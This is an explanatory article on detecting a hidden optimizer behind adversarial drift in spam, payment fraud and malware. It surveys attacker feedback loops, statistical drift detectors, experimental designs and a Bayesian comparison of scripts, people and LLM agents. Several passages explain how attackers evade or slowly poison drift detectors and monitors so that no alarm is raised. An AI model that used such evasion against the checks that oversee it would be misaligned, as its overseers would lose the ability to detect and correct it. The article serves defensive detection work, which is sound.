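# Inferring a hidden optimizer from how quickly adversarial behavior adapts

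## What a hidden optimizer is and how attackers get feedback

A hidden optimizer is a process that an observer cannot see and that uses the results of past actions to choose new ones that score higher on some goal, such as mail delivered or money stolen. People who send spam, test stolen payment cards, write malware or run fake accounts tend to change what they do when the defenses against them change. The defender sees the messages, payments and files, but rarely who or what chose them. The question is whether the speed and form of an attacker's changes can show that a hidden optimizer exists, and whether it is a person, an ordinary program or an AI system.

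One early case involves SpamAssassin, a free mail filter that scores each message against a large set of published rules. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, a wiki discussion from about 2005, Loren Wilton wrote that after someone posted the text of a new rule to the users' mailing list, the rule lost about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within 16 hours, and was "virtually useless" within a week. According to Wilton, this did not happen when people discussed a rule on the list without posting it, or when the rule shipped inside the software, where anyone could read it. Wilton gave no counts, so the figures are an experienced user's estimate.

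Several things could have changed the spam in that week:

- A person or team read the posting, or noticed that less mail was getting through, and edited the message.
- A script switched to a prepared alternative. A script is a program whose author fixed all its actions and fallbacks before the attack began.
- Random variation carried the messages out of the rule's reach by luck, because the sending software rewords everything anyway.
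- Population selection thinned out the senders. Those whose template the rule caught gave up, and other people's spam made up more of the total.
- An automated search sent several versions, counted which ones arrived and sent more of those. Websites do the same in A/B testing, when they show visitors two versions of a page and keep the one that earns more clicks.
- An LLM agent rewrote the message. This is a large language model with tools, which chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again.

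The LLM agent was not available in 2005. For an attack in 2026 all six are live.

The spam might also have changed for reasons unrelated to the rule. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* tracked words in one archive of spam from 2002 and found that the vocabulary of the "Nigerian money" scam surged in a single week, while "christmas" surged late in the year. Engineers call such a change concept drift when it makes a classifier's learned rule less accurate. The drift is natural if its causes are unrelated to the defense, and adversarial if opponents are reacting to the deployed classifier. Natural drift could explain part of Wilton's observation, because people probably post a rule when a current run of spam is annoying them, and that run would eventually end even without the rule. The rules that were only discussed are a useful comparison, but nobody assigned rules to the two groups at random.

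### Adaptation and what resembles it

Adaptation is a change in behavior that depends on feedback about what worked, while variation is a change that doesn't. A single altered message could be either, because the difference is in what the sender would have done if the results had been different.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base a formal definition of an agent on that counterfactual. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In one example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter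 cuts the 0.9 to 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also reduces the flow, but it does nothing in response if someone widens the pipe. To tell the mouse from the rock, an observer has to change the consequences rather than rely on a record of good results, and the mouse must have some way of finding out about the change.

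The same paper's reasoning about thermostats also applies to attack software. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adjust, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a spam script cannot adapt by itself, but the script together with an author who rewrites it every Monday can, and the recipient of the mail is observing this combined system.

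Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from many starting points towards a small set of target states despite disturbances. Spam that keeps arriving despite each new filter fits this definition, but as Kenton and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent. *Agents and Devices* (2018) instead describes how an observer can use prior knowledge to compute the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device.

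A change in a system's behavior can also reveal its goal. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), if a system changes its behavior once an outcome is guaranteed regardless of what it does, then it intended that outcome. For example, if a mail provider guaranteed delivery to a suspected spammer, and the spammer then stopped disguising the word "viagra", the disguise had been meant to secure delivery. By the paper's own account, this test may attribute intent to a very broad range of systems.

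Population selection is harder to tell from adaptation because the total responds to the defense in both cases. If 20 of 100 equally active senders use a format that a new rule catches, and half of those 20 quit, the format's share of the spam falls from 20% to about 11% (10 of 90), even though no sender has changed their messages. Whether any pattern in the totals could rule out selection requires a separate formal argument.

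### The feedback loop

An optimizing attacker acts, observes the outcome, updates and acts again. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, in *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, observed this loop in the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers that sent spam. From late December 2007 to early February 2008, they ran 16 copies of the malware behind it and recorded the traffic between the bots and their operators. A bot requested work and received message templates, word lists to fill them and roughly 1,000 addresses per batch. It sent the mail and then reported back, with an error code in place of each address that had failed. Delivery succeeded for only a sixth of the addresses, and such reports let a spammer remove dead ones before the next round.

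Storm also produced pure variation. One of its macros filled part of the message header with two random strings of two to six letters, separated by a dot, regardless of whether the previous batch had arrived or bounced. People had built the macro language in response to filters, so the distinction between a thermostat and its designer applies here too.

The most suggestive find was a template sent to just four addresses, all at large mail providers, followed a few hours later by a modified version sent to the same four. Kreibich and colleagues suspected that the operator was testing the message against the providers' filters, but they could not see what the operator saw in those mailboxes. They also recorded more than 170,000 templates, about 22,000 of them distinct, and inferred constant tuning from this. That inference is weaker, because a count of templates doesn't show whether a new one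 followed a failure.

How much an attacker can learn depends on the feedback they receive. In 2010, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues gained access to 16 servers of another botnet, Cutwail, which they describe in *The Underground Economy of Spam*. Of Cutwail's delivery errors, 53.3% came from invalid addresses and 16.9% from blacklisting of the sending machine. Only 3.5% of mail servers reported to the bots that the content looked like spam. Ordinary bounces are therefore useful for cleaning address lists but give little help with improving the text. Cutwail provided better feedback on the text by running a copy of SpamAssassin on each control server, so a customer could adjust a template until it passed.

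Payment card declines can give attackers very exact feedback. The payments company Stripe gives merchants separate codes for a wrong security number, a wrong expiry date, insufficient funds and dozens of other reasons for declining a charge. As Stripe's *What is card testing fraud?* explains, a decline for a wrong expiry date confirms that the card number is real, so the thief only needs to try other dates. Some thieves do this by hand, "adjusting based on decline codes". Others run scripts over large batches and, as Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* describes, collect the card issuers' responses to sort valid cards from invalid ones. Defenders can make this feedback less exact. When Stripe suspects fraud, or when a card is lost or stolen, it tells the merchant to show the customer only a generic decline.

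Malware authors can get feedback before they attack anyone. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes AVCheck, a service that let developers test whether various antivirus programs would detect their files. Dutch, US and Finnish authorities shut it down in May 2025. ITPro's *AVCheck cyber crime service snared in police takedown* quotes an FBI agent as saying that attackers use such services to "refine their weapons".

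Operators of fake accounts get a coarser signal. When an account is removed, they learn that something failed, but often not what. An intruder in a computer network can learn from error messages that a port is closed, a password is wrong, or an exploit does not run on this software version.

### Automated, optimizing or AI

Whether an attack was automated, whether it was optimizing, and whether it used AI are separate questions, but reports of attacks often treat them as one. McKee (2026), a security researcher at the company Rapid7, objects to this habit in SC Media's *When are attacks truly driven by AI?*. A traditional automated attack scans, checks a condition, exploits what it finds and moves on, following logic the attacker set in advance. It can be extremely fast without optimizing anything. McKee reserves "AI-enabled" for attacks in which AI helps decide what to do next and adapts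 to outcomes, and classifies a recent wave of break-ins to Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls as "highly automated" instead.

That scale runs from fixed automation to adaptive AI, so it has no place for Cutwail, whose users were tuning templates against a filter in 2010 without any AI. It also does not easily fit the intruder described in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a person or small group that compromised over 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. (AWS does not say whether these are the break-ins McKee had in mind.) The intruder used commercial language models to plan the attacks and write much of the tooling, but could not debug failed exploits and, in Amazon's assessment, "struggles to adapt when conditions differ from the plan". When a network was well defended, the intruder looked for an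 easier one. That is a response to failure, but a script that tries the next address after each failure would behave in the same way.

| Case | Automated? | Optimizing? | AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry and Mirai, malware that spread by fixed rules | Yes | No | No |
| Storm's random header text | Yes | No | No |
| A thief trying cards by hand | No | Yes | No |
| Cutwail users tuning a template | Partly | Yes | No |
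| The FortiGate intruder in the AWS report | Largely | Weakly | Yes, for plans and tools |

### Speed and structure

An outside observer has two kinds of evidence, of which speed is the easier to measure. Response latency is the time between a defensive change or a failed action and the opponent's changed behavior. Even with good data, the measured latency depends on which event is taken as the start. The well-documented history of one SpamAssassin rule illustrates this. The rule matched a peculiar format in the strings that separate the parts of an email. A contributor proposed it on 15 May 2004, it entered the public code repository the next day, and it reached ordinary users with the mid-September release. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) plotted the rule's hits in two-hour windows from January 2004 to May 2005. Hits stayed about level while the rule was only in the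 repository and declined slightly after the release. In May 2005 the rule was still catching a good portion of the spam.

This looks like the opposite of Wilton's 16 hours, and the post suggests reasons. Many spammers probably used pirated sending software and could not get updates, and SpamAssassin may have mattered less to them than the filters at AOL, then a very large mail provider. Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* explains that the sending software's developer has to fix the program and release a new version, and then the spammers have to install it, which can take several months. Latency is the sum of such delays, so even a fast person or program will look slow if its changes are distributed slowly.

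The opposite error is also possible. When a Cutwail template that had already passed the attacker's local copy of SpamAssassin got through a recipient's copy, it appeared to succeed on the first try. All the failures had happened on the attacker's own server, so recipients could not see how quickly the attacker had adapted.

Structure means what changed, in which direction, and whether the change fits the cause of the failure. A participant's mailing-list post, signed Bob, roughly describes the idea by saying that Razor and Pyzor, two services that share fingerprints of known spam, made spammers tweak the content, while Bayesian filters, which weigh the words in a message, made them try to bury it. Fawcett collected examples, including "v.ia.g.ra" and words split by invisible HTML comments. A reader still sees the intended word, but a filter searching for it finds nothing. A seasonal change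 in what people are selling would be unlikely to produce such disguises. Added nonsense words are weaker evidence, because software may insert them from the start without using any feedback.

A change in spam can show what type of filter spammers are evading without showing whose filter it is. In 2002 and 2003, spam began to carry "hash-busters", random text that gives each copy a different fingerprint. SpamAssassin's developers assumed that spammers were responding to the fingerprint filters Razor and Pyzor, whose code was public. They later learned from a spam program's documentation that its maker had added the feature to beat a secret system of the same type at AOL. Spammers had apparently worked out how to evade AOL's system by trial and error, perhaps by sending hand-edited messages to test accounts. The developers were right that the random text was aimed at a fingerprint filter, but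 the timing encouraged them to pick the wrong one. If spammers did test hand-edited messages, they were optimizing with very little automation.

Defenders need the answer first to predict how long a rule will work. A rule against the phrase "My Wife, Jody", from a 1990s chain letter, caught spam for years because people copied the letter word for word. A rule may last a week against an opponent who reads the mailing list. Apache SpamAssassin's developers concluded that they should publish new rules faster, since an open-source project could not keep them secret.

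It also affects the choice of countermeasure. Hiding the reason for a declined card causes honest customers some inconvenience and does little against a script that ignores the reason. SC Media's column makes a similar division for intrusions, with quick patching and reduced exposure against fixed automation, and deception and human oversight against attackers who adapt.

An attacker's behavior usually reveals the type of process behind it, but not who runs it. The feedback channel may reveal more. Kreibich and colleagues proposed that a mail provider look for a message that goes to a few accounts, gets flagged as spam, and is then sent in slightly altered form to many more people. Whoever logs in to read those first few accounts is probably the spammer.

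## Statistical tests that detect a change in attacks

To time an attacker's reaction, a defender first has to detect that the attacks changed and estimate roughly when. Engineers do this with drift detectors, statistical tests that run alongside a classifier and raise an alarm when recent data differ too much from earlier data. Some came from factory quality control and others from general machine learning, so most don't account for an opponent.

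*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines concept drift as a change in the joint probability P(X, y), where X is the features of an item, such as the words in a message or the amount of a payment, and y is its true label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The change may be in P(X), how common the features are, or in P(y|X), how likely an item with given features is to be malicious. If spammers switch to shorter messages, P(X) changes. If a phrase that used to occur almost only in spam becomes common in newsletters, P(y|X) changes, and a filter that relies on the phrase starts to make mistakes. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury et al., 2020) points out that dividing a classifier's errors between such causes can be extremely difficult, and that security researchers commonly call all these changes concept drift.

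Computing an error rate requires knowing each item's true label, and in security these labels are scarce and slow to obtain. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, a paper from the travel site Booking.com, write that an investigator takes minutes to days to review a case, while outside notices of fraud, such as those from card issuers, take days to weeks. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day.

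### Tests based on the error rate

E. S. Page published the oldest of these tests, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. After each observation it adds a score to a running sum. The score is positive if the observation is more likely after the suspected change than before it, and negative otherwise. In the notation of *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), slightly simplified:

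Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ)))

Here p₀(xₙ) is the probability of observation xₙ before the change, and p₁(xₙ) is its probability afterwards. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long run of observations that favor no change can't build up a negative total that later evidence of a change would have to offset.

Suppose that a spam filter normally misses 10% of the spam, and its operator wants to know if this rises to 30%. A miss is three times as likely after the change, so each miss adds ln 3, or 1.10. A catch is slightly less likely than before, and adds ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25. With a threshold of 5, five misses in a row are enough for an alarm, and it takes between four and five catches to cancel one miss. While the filter works normally, the sum tends to fall by about 0.12 per message and stays close to zero. Once the miss rate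 is 30%, it rises on average by

0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251 = 0.154

per message, and reaches 5 after about 5/0.154, or 33, labeled messages. (This is a first approximation. The resets at zero bring the true average nearer to 30.)

If the operator gets one label an hour, 33 labels take more than a day. An observer who counts from the release of a new rule to the alarm is therefore measuring three things at once:

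measured latency = attacker's latency + labeling delay + detection delay

If a spammer needs 16 hours to get around the rule, as Wilton estimated for SpamAssassin, the alarm comes after about 49 hours, even if each label is available immediately. The detection delay also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly 20 hours in this example. So you can't tell from a single alarm whether the attacker reacted within minutes or took half a day, a difference that might distinguish a program from a person. With 80 labels a day, the average detection delay falls to ten hours. The last time the sum was zero before the alarm is also a useful estimate of when the change began.

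A lower threshold would raise the alarm earlier but cause more false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains the trade-off. A threshold of ln γ ensures an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. For a threshold of 5, that guarantee is e⁵, or about 148 messages, though the actual average in the spam example is around 2,000. Lorden showed in 1971 that for large γ, no test with the same guarantee can have a worst-case average delay much below ln γ divided by the average score after the change. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion. So the wait of about 33 labels is mostly due to the limited information in the labels, and a better algorithm wouldn't remove it.

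These results assume that the operator knows both probabilities in advance, but an attacker can choose the second. If the miss rate rises from 10% to only 15%, the sum in the example still tends to fall, so the alarm goes off only after an unlucky run of misses, which takes a few hundred labels. Statisticians can estimate or approximate the unknown distribution. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) calculates how much an approximate score can lengthen the delay, but does not claim that its own rules are optimal.

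The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative that doesn't need a miss rate fixed beforehand. It adds up how far each observation xᵢ lies above the average so far, x̄ᵢ, after subtracting a small tolerance δ:

mₜ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ), with an alarm when mₜ − min(m₁, …, mₜ) > λ

A smaller λ gives faster detection but more false alarms (*NOMAD*, 2025). According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), the quality-control literature often cites Page but not Hinkley, while concept-drift researchers use the joint name Page-Hinkley, and the two groups set the reference level differently. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies a two-sided version of the test to the average level of network traffic, with one sum for increases, another for decreases, and an optional factor that gives old evidence less weight.

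The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, compares the classifier's error rate with the best it has achieved. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, start from the fact that an error rate pᵢ measured over i examples has a standard deviation of

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

The method stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest, as pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ. It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ, and declares drift at pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ. The classifier then learns a new model from the examples that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls again before drift is declared, the method treats the warning as a false alarm.

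Gama and colleagues tested this method on eight artificial datasets. On one with an abrupt change, it reduced a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%, but a simpler learner, the perceptron, improved little on most of the datasets. On census data from a single point in time, where no drift was expected, the method detected none.

For the spam filter, DDM is slower than CUSUM. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 30% after 1,000 labeled messages, DDM gives a warning after about 50 more messages and an alarm after about 104. If the rise comes after 10,000 messages, the alarm takes about 310, because the longer history dilutes the new errors. Khan and Sadaoui describe a later variant, RDDM, that discards old samples for this reason. A defender who compares the alarm dates of two filters could easily mistake a difference in history length for a difference in attacker speed.

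Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, relieved the user of having to guess how much history to keep. Their method, ADWIN, stores a window of recent results and tries different ways of cutting it into an older part of n₀ results and a newer part of n₁. If the two averages differ by more than a bound, ADWIN drops the older part, so the window shrinks after a change and grows again in quiet periods. For a window of |W| results and a chosen error probability δ, the bound is

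ε = √( ln(4|W|/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

With 1,000 old labels and δ = 0.05, the rise from 10% to 30% exceeds this bound after about 170 new labels. ADWIN's guarantees don't require the user to know what the change will look like, but as a result it takes longer to detect the change.

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 detectors on artificial and real data streams, scoring each by the accuracy of a classifier retrained after every alarm. Most users want that accuracy from a detector, but it is only indirect evidence of how accurately the alarms identify when the change happened, which a study of response latency depends on.

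### Tests for data without labels

When labels are late or missing, a defender can still check whether this week's items look like last month's. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. For message length, for example, it calculates the share of old messages and the share of new messages that fall below each possible length. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the windowed version that Khan and Sadaoui describe, with n items in each window and a significance level α, drift is present if the gap exceeds √(−ln α / n). For 100 messages per window and α = 0.01, that threshold is 0.21, so the test raises an alarm if 40% of last month's spam was under 200 words and 65% of this week's is. A classifier with 1,000 features would need 1,000 such tests, and at that significance level about ten could raise an alarm by chance.

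Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features together. It needs a function k that gives the similarity of two items, and then combines three averages:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If old and new items come from the same distribution, an old item is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the terms cancel. A common way to set the threshold is to shuffle the "old" and "new" tags many times and measure how large the value gets by chance. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) applies MMD to malware, along with a clustering method and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the old samples and flags new ones that fall outside it. The study avoids error-based tests because of their limitations for malware.

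Tests that don't use labels respond to many changes that don't make the classifier less accurate. For example, a new greeting in everyone's email changes the data without making the filter any worse. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, call this oversensitivity "excessive paranoia". To reduce it, their earlier method, MD3, counts only the items close to the classifier's decision boundary, where a change is more likely to cause errors.

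The opposite failure, a missed change, is harder to repair. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a study of network attacks, notes that drift can invalidate a classifier's boundary while the distribution of the observed data stays the same. Sethi and Kantardzic describe how an attacker might cause this by learning enough about the training data to make attacks match legitimate items in every feature the classifier uses. A test that doesn't use labels would then miss the change while losses grew, and retraining on the same features would not help.

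### Rejecting items that the classifier cannot judge

The tests so far compare groups of items. Transcend, a framework for malware detectors, instead asks of each new file whether it resembles the training examples closely enough for the classifier's verdict to be trustworthy. It uses conformal p-values, which rank the new file against known ones. Barbero and colleagues, who built an improved version called Transcendent, start with a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the less an item resembles its class. It might be the distance from the center of the class, or the share of decision trees that vote against the verdict. Then

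p = (known examples of the predicted class that score at least as high as the new item) / (all known examples of that class)

If the classifier calls an app benign, and only 20 of 1,000 known benign apps are at least as unusual, p is 0.02. Each class has its own threshold, and an app whose p falls below it goes to an analyst. Barbero and colleagues searched randomly for thresholds that would maximize F₁ on the accepted apps while rejecting fewer than 15% of all apps. F₁ combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct.

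They trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it month by month to the end of 2018, with 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps in all. Without rejection, the classifier was worse than random within a year. Two of the three versions of Transcendent kept F₁ above 0.8 on the accepted apps for two years, and the classifier would have missed all the malware that these two rejected. This meant rejecting about 26 apps a day. A threshold on the classifier's own probability worked much less well, probably because a classifier can assign high probabilities to its predictions on items unlike any in its training data.

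The same paper also found a fault in the original test of Transcend. The earlier researchers had created drift by joining two separate collections of apps. By one measure, the old and new malware in the joined data differed more than three times as much as in the collection that spans the five years. Some of the drift they detected came from how they had assembled the data.

Much of the recent work tries to identify what changed as well as when, which is closer to evidence about structure. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) reviews several examples. CADE flags drifting samples and explains why they are new, and DREAM does the same for Android malware in terms of behavior. Kalný and colleagues used a benchmark of dated samples to train decision trees on successive periods for six malware families, then measured drift by comparing the trees.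 Jurečková and Jureček compared rules learned from original malware with rules learned from artificially evolved variants to find which features' values had changed. A list of changed features doesn't by itself show why they changed. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) names new functions, obfuscation and adaptation to other environments as the main sources of drift in malware. Obfuscation is plausibly a response to detection, but a new function may only mean that the malware's author wants it to do something else.

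### Marks of adversarial drift

A drift alarm is evidence that something changed. It contains no information about who changed it, or whether anyone did so on purpose. Sethi and Kantardzic list three characteristics that distinguish adversarial drift from the ordinary kind:

- Only the malicious class changes.
- The change depends on the deployed classifier, because the attacker learns about that classifier before trying to evade it.
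- The change lowers that classifier's performance.

A defender can check for the first mark by measuring drift separately in each class. In the Android data, the share of malware that Transcendent rejected rose as the classifier's performance declined, while the share of benign apps it rejected stayed fairly stable. Barbero and colleagues took this as support for their view that changes in malware caused most of the decline. But malicious items also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier, as when spam starts to mention Christmas.

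The third mark, a drop in the classifier's performance, is weak evidence because defenders mostly investigate after a drop, so nearly every change they examine has one. It also leaves out attackers who reacted to the classifier and failed. Their failed attempts would be useful evidence of a hidden optimizer, but they won't appear in a record of error rates.

Tax and colleagues give an example in which the first and third marks can appear without fraudsters adapting. An online shop has one fraud model at login and another at payment. When engineers improve the login model, it stops more fraudsters early, which changes the mix of fraud that reaches the payment model. If the remaining cases are harder to recognize, the payment model's performance drops, and only the malicious class has changed.

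The inference therefore depends mostly on the second mark, which is whether the attacks would have changed differently if the defender had deployed a different classifier, or none. This resembles the counterfactual in Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. In Sethi and Kantardzic's simulations, the attacks would have changed differently, because the attack program submits samples to the deployed classifier, notes which ones pass as legitimate, and generates further attacks by mixing and slightly altering those. Their detection framework found the resulting drift using labels for fewer than 6% of the items on average, while conventional methods with partial labels missed it. A defender facing real attacks can't read the attacker's program, and so needs a comparison to judge whether the attacks depend on the classifier.

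### Connecting a change to a defense

An interrupted time series is the simplest design. The defender records some measure Y of the attacks for a long time before and after a release at time T, and fits a line with a possible break:

Yₜ = a + bt + cAₜ + dAₜ(t − T) + error

Aₜ is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c is the sudden jump, and d is the change in slope. The history of the SpamAssassin rule from 2004 is suitable data for this because the rule's publication and release dates are known.

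If Y is the amount of spam delivered, it would show a break as soon as a new rule took effect, even if no spammer reacted. A better measure is the share of all attempts, including blocked ones, that use the format the rule catches. The design also assumes that the old trend would have continued without the new rule. That is doubtful for rules like those Wilton described, which people may have posted when a run of spam was already near its end. Releasing rules on dates fixed in advance or drawn at random would remove this objection.

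Staggered releases add a comparison group. Suppose a mail provider introduces a rule against one attack format in March in one region and in May in another. By late April, the format's share of attempts has fallen from 40% to 10% in the first region and from 40% to 35% in the second. The second region's 5-point fall estimates what would have happened without the rule, so the estimated reaction to the rule is the remaining 25 points of the first region's fall. If the second region also shows a large fall soon after the rule is introduced there, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. With several regions, the defender can also check whether the lag is the same each time.

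The strongest comparison is a randomized holdout, in which the defender leaves a random part of the traffic without the new defense. Tax and colleagues describe a common practice of this sort in e-commerce. A company always approves a certain percentage of transactions to learn which are fraudulent, because it never gets a confirmed label for a payment it blocked. In doing so, it knowingly lets some fraud through.

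Such a holdout gives unbiased labels, but it may not help much in detecting adaptation. If the company randomizes single payments, a thief who tries 100 stolen cards finds that most fail and a few work, and changes tactics based on the whole batch. The same tactics then appear in both groups. To see a reaction, the company would have to randomize whatever unit receives the feedback, such as a merchant, a group of linked accounts or a whole country. This leaves fewer units to compare, so the results are less precise.

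Larger units don't solve the problem if attackers share information. Suppose 60% of the attackers who face a new rule abandon the format it catches. If 40% of attackers in the holdout also abandon it, because they heard about the rule on a forum or use the same software, the comparison shows an effect of only 20 points. If everyone hears about the rule, the comparison shows no effect, and the defender may wrongly attribute the change to natural drift. This kind of spillover happened with the "hash-busters" aimed at AOL's filter, which also appeared in mail to people who had nothing to do with AOL.

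Attackers can bias the result the other way by moving between groups. A fraudster who finds a defended shop difficult may use the same method at an undefended one. This lowers the fraud count in the defended group and raises it in the undefended group, so the difference overstates how much fraud the defense prevented. A defender can look for both problems by tracking linked accounts across the groups and by including some places so remote from the release that word of it is unlikely to reach them. Even an experiment without these problems establishes only that the defense caused the change in attacks. To rule out population selection, the defender also has to follow individual senders or accounts.

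### False leads

Few defenders have run such experiments, so they often have to interpret an alarm from its timing and shape. Tax and colleagues suggest that changes to a website tend to cause sudden drift, because new code takes effect all at once, while fraudsters tend to cause gradual drift as they do more of what works and less of what fails. They list reliably telling the two apart as an open research problem. Companies often try out a new page on a fraction of users first, so drift from a website change can also arrive in stages. Attacks can also change suddenly, because a spam program's developer can alter the output of many senders with one update.

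Seasonal change is the easiest false lead to rule out if the defender has several years of data, because they can compare the same weeks across years. A new service has no such record, so its first December may look like an attack. An exceptional event such as COVID-19 has no earlier year to compare with.

A change in labeling can produce an alarm when neither the attackers nor the filter has changed. Suppose a filter misses 10 of 100 spam messages, and analysts then decide that 29 marketing newsletters it let through also count as spam. The filter has now missed 39 of 129, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 30%, as in the CUSUM example. Malware researchers make similar decisions when they choose how many antivirus programs must flag a file before they call it malicious. In their tests, Barbero and colleagues used files flagged by at least 40 programs for one collection and at least 5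 for another. A defender who wants to use the alarm as evidence should therefore keep some old items and relabel them under the current rules.

According to Tax and colleagues, fraudsters occasionally retry old methods to check whether the defense still catches them. If the classifier has been retrained only on recent data, an old method may work again and cause an alarm. The retry is adaptation if its success leads the fraudster to use the method more, but its latency is unrelated to the latest release. A script that rotates through ten templates would also bring each one back, without using any feedback. The dates of earlier appearances help distinguish retries from a fixed rotation, which should continue on schedule whatever the defender does.

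Finally, an attacker can attack the drift detector itself. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) consider an attacker who injects false data that imitate drift. They call this "adversarial concept drift", though the term can also mean any drift caused by a reaction to the classifier. The fake drift can make the system retrain on false data or adapt more slowly to a real change. They distinguish attacks that corrupt single examples from attacks that inject a whole false pattern, and argue that existing detectors cannot tell either from real drift.

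Their own detector is a neural network that learns a compressed description of the data stream and uses its errors in reconstructing new items to detect drift. A modified training procedure limits the influence of corrupted examples. They report high robustness in experiments with injected attacks, but those attacks were of the types the detector was built to resist.

An attacker can also poison a detector slowly enough to avoid an alarm. The Page-Hinkley test compares new results with an average that includes the recent past, so if the attacks grow very gradually, the average rises with them and the difference may never exceed the tolerance. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, describe this risk for an industrial plant whose intrusion detector retrains itself periodically. An attacker who controls a few sensors changes their readings a little at a time, in a direction that triggers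 neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector, until the system has learned the false values as normal. Even if the attacker were adjusting every step in response to the defense, the record would contain no alarm from which to measure the latency.

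## What can be inferred from the way an adversary responds

A defender who knows that a defense caused an attack to change still has to identify what adapted the attack. A script, a person and an LLM agent can each occasionally produce almost any response, so the defender has to estimate how much more often one of them would produce the observed response than the others. The defender can then use Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with their prior beliefs.

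### A script, a person or an LLM agent

Suppose an intruder sends a command to a server, and the server rejects it with an error message about an unsupported option. Forty seconds later, the intruder sends the command again without that option. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Script | Person | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
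| Chance of a changed attempt within a minute | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the change fits the failure | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Probability given the speed alone | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Probability given the fit alone | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Probability given both | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

To account for the speed, the defender multiplies each probability in the first row by the chance below it. This gives 0.35 for the script, 0.005 for the person and 0.04 for the LLM agent. The LLM agent's share of the total is 0.04/0.395, or about 10%. The defender then multiplies these results by the chance that the change fits, which gives 0.007, 0.003 and 0.028, and the LLM agent's share rises to about 74%.

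A changed attempt within a minute is 40 times as likely from the LLM agent as from the person, but only 1.6 times as likely as from the script. An investigator who knows only that an intrusion was very fast can therefore largely rule out a person at a keyboard, but has little evidence about whether it came from an LLM agent or a script. A change that fits the failure helps distinguish those two, since it is 35 times as likely from the LLM agent as from the script. It is only about 1.2 times as likely from the LLM agent as from the person, so it is weak evidence against a person.

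Slowness is weaker evidence than speed. According to the table, a minute without a changed attempt would lower the probability of an LLM agent from 5% to below 2%. But the agent's operator can add a delay with one line of code, while a person can't read and type fifty times faster.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probabilities in the first row. If the defender had given the LLM agent a starting probability of 1% instead of 5%, and the script 74%, the same two observations would raise the LLM agent's probability only to 35%. For the spam of 2005, the LLM agent's starting probability was zero, so no observation could have raised it.

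Multiplying the two chances assumes that speed and fit are independent within each column, and they probably aren't. A person who reacts within a minute has had little time to read the error message, so a fast change from a person is less likely to fit than a slow one. Scripts probably show the opposite pattern. If the author prepared a fallback for this error, the script uses it immediately, so most of a script's fitting changes are fast. If all of them are, 4% of its fast changes fit rather than 2%, and the probability of an LLM agent falls from 74% to 62%. The worst combination of dependencies compatible with the table's rates lowers it to 57%.

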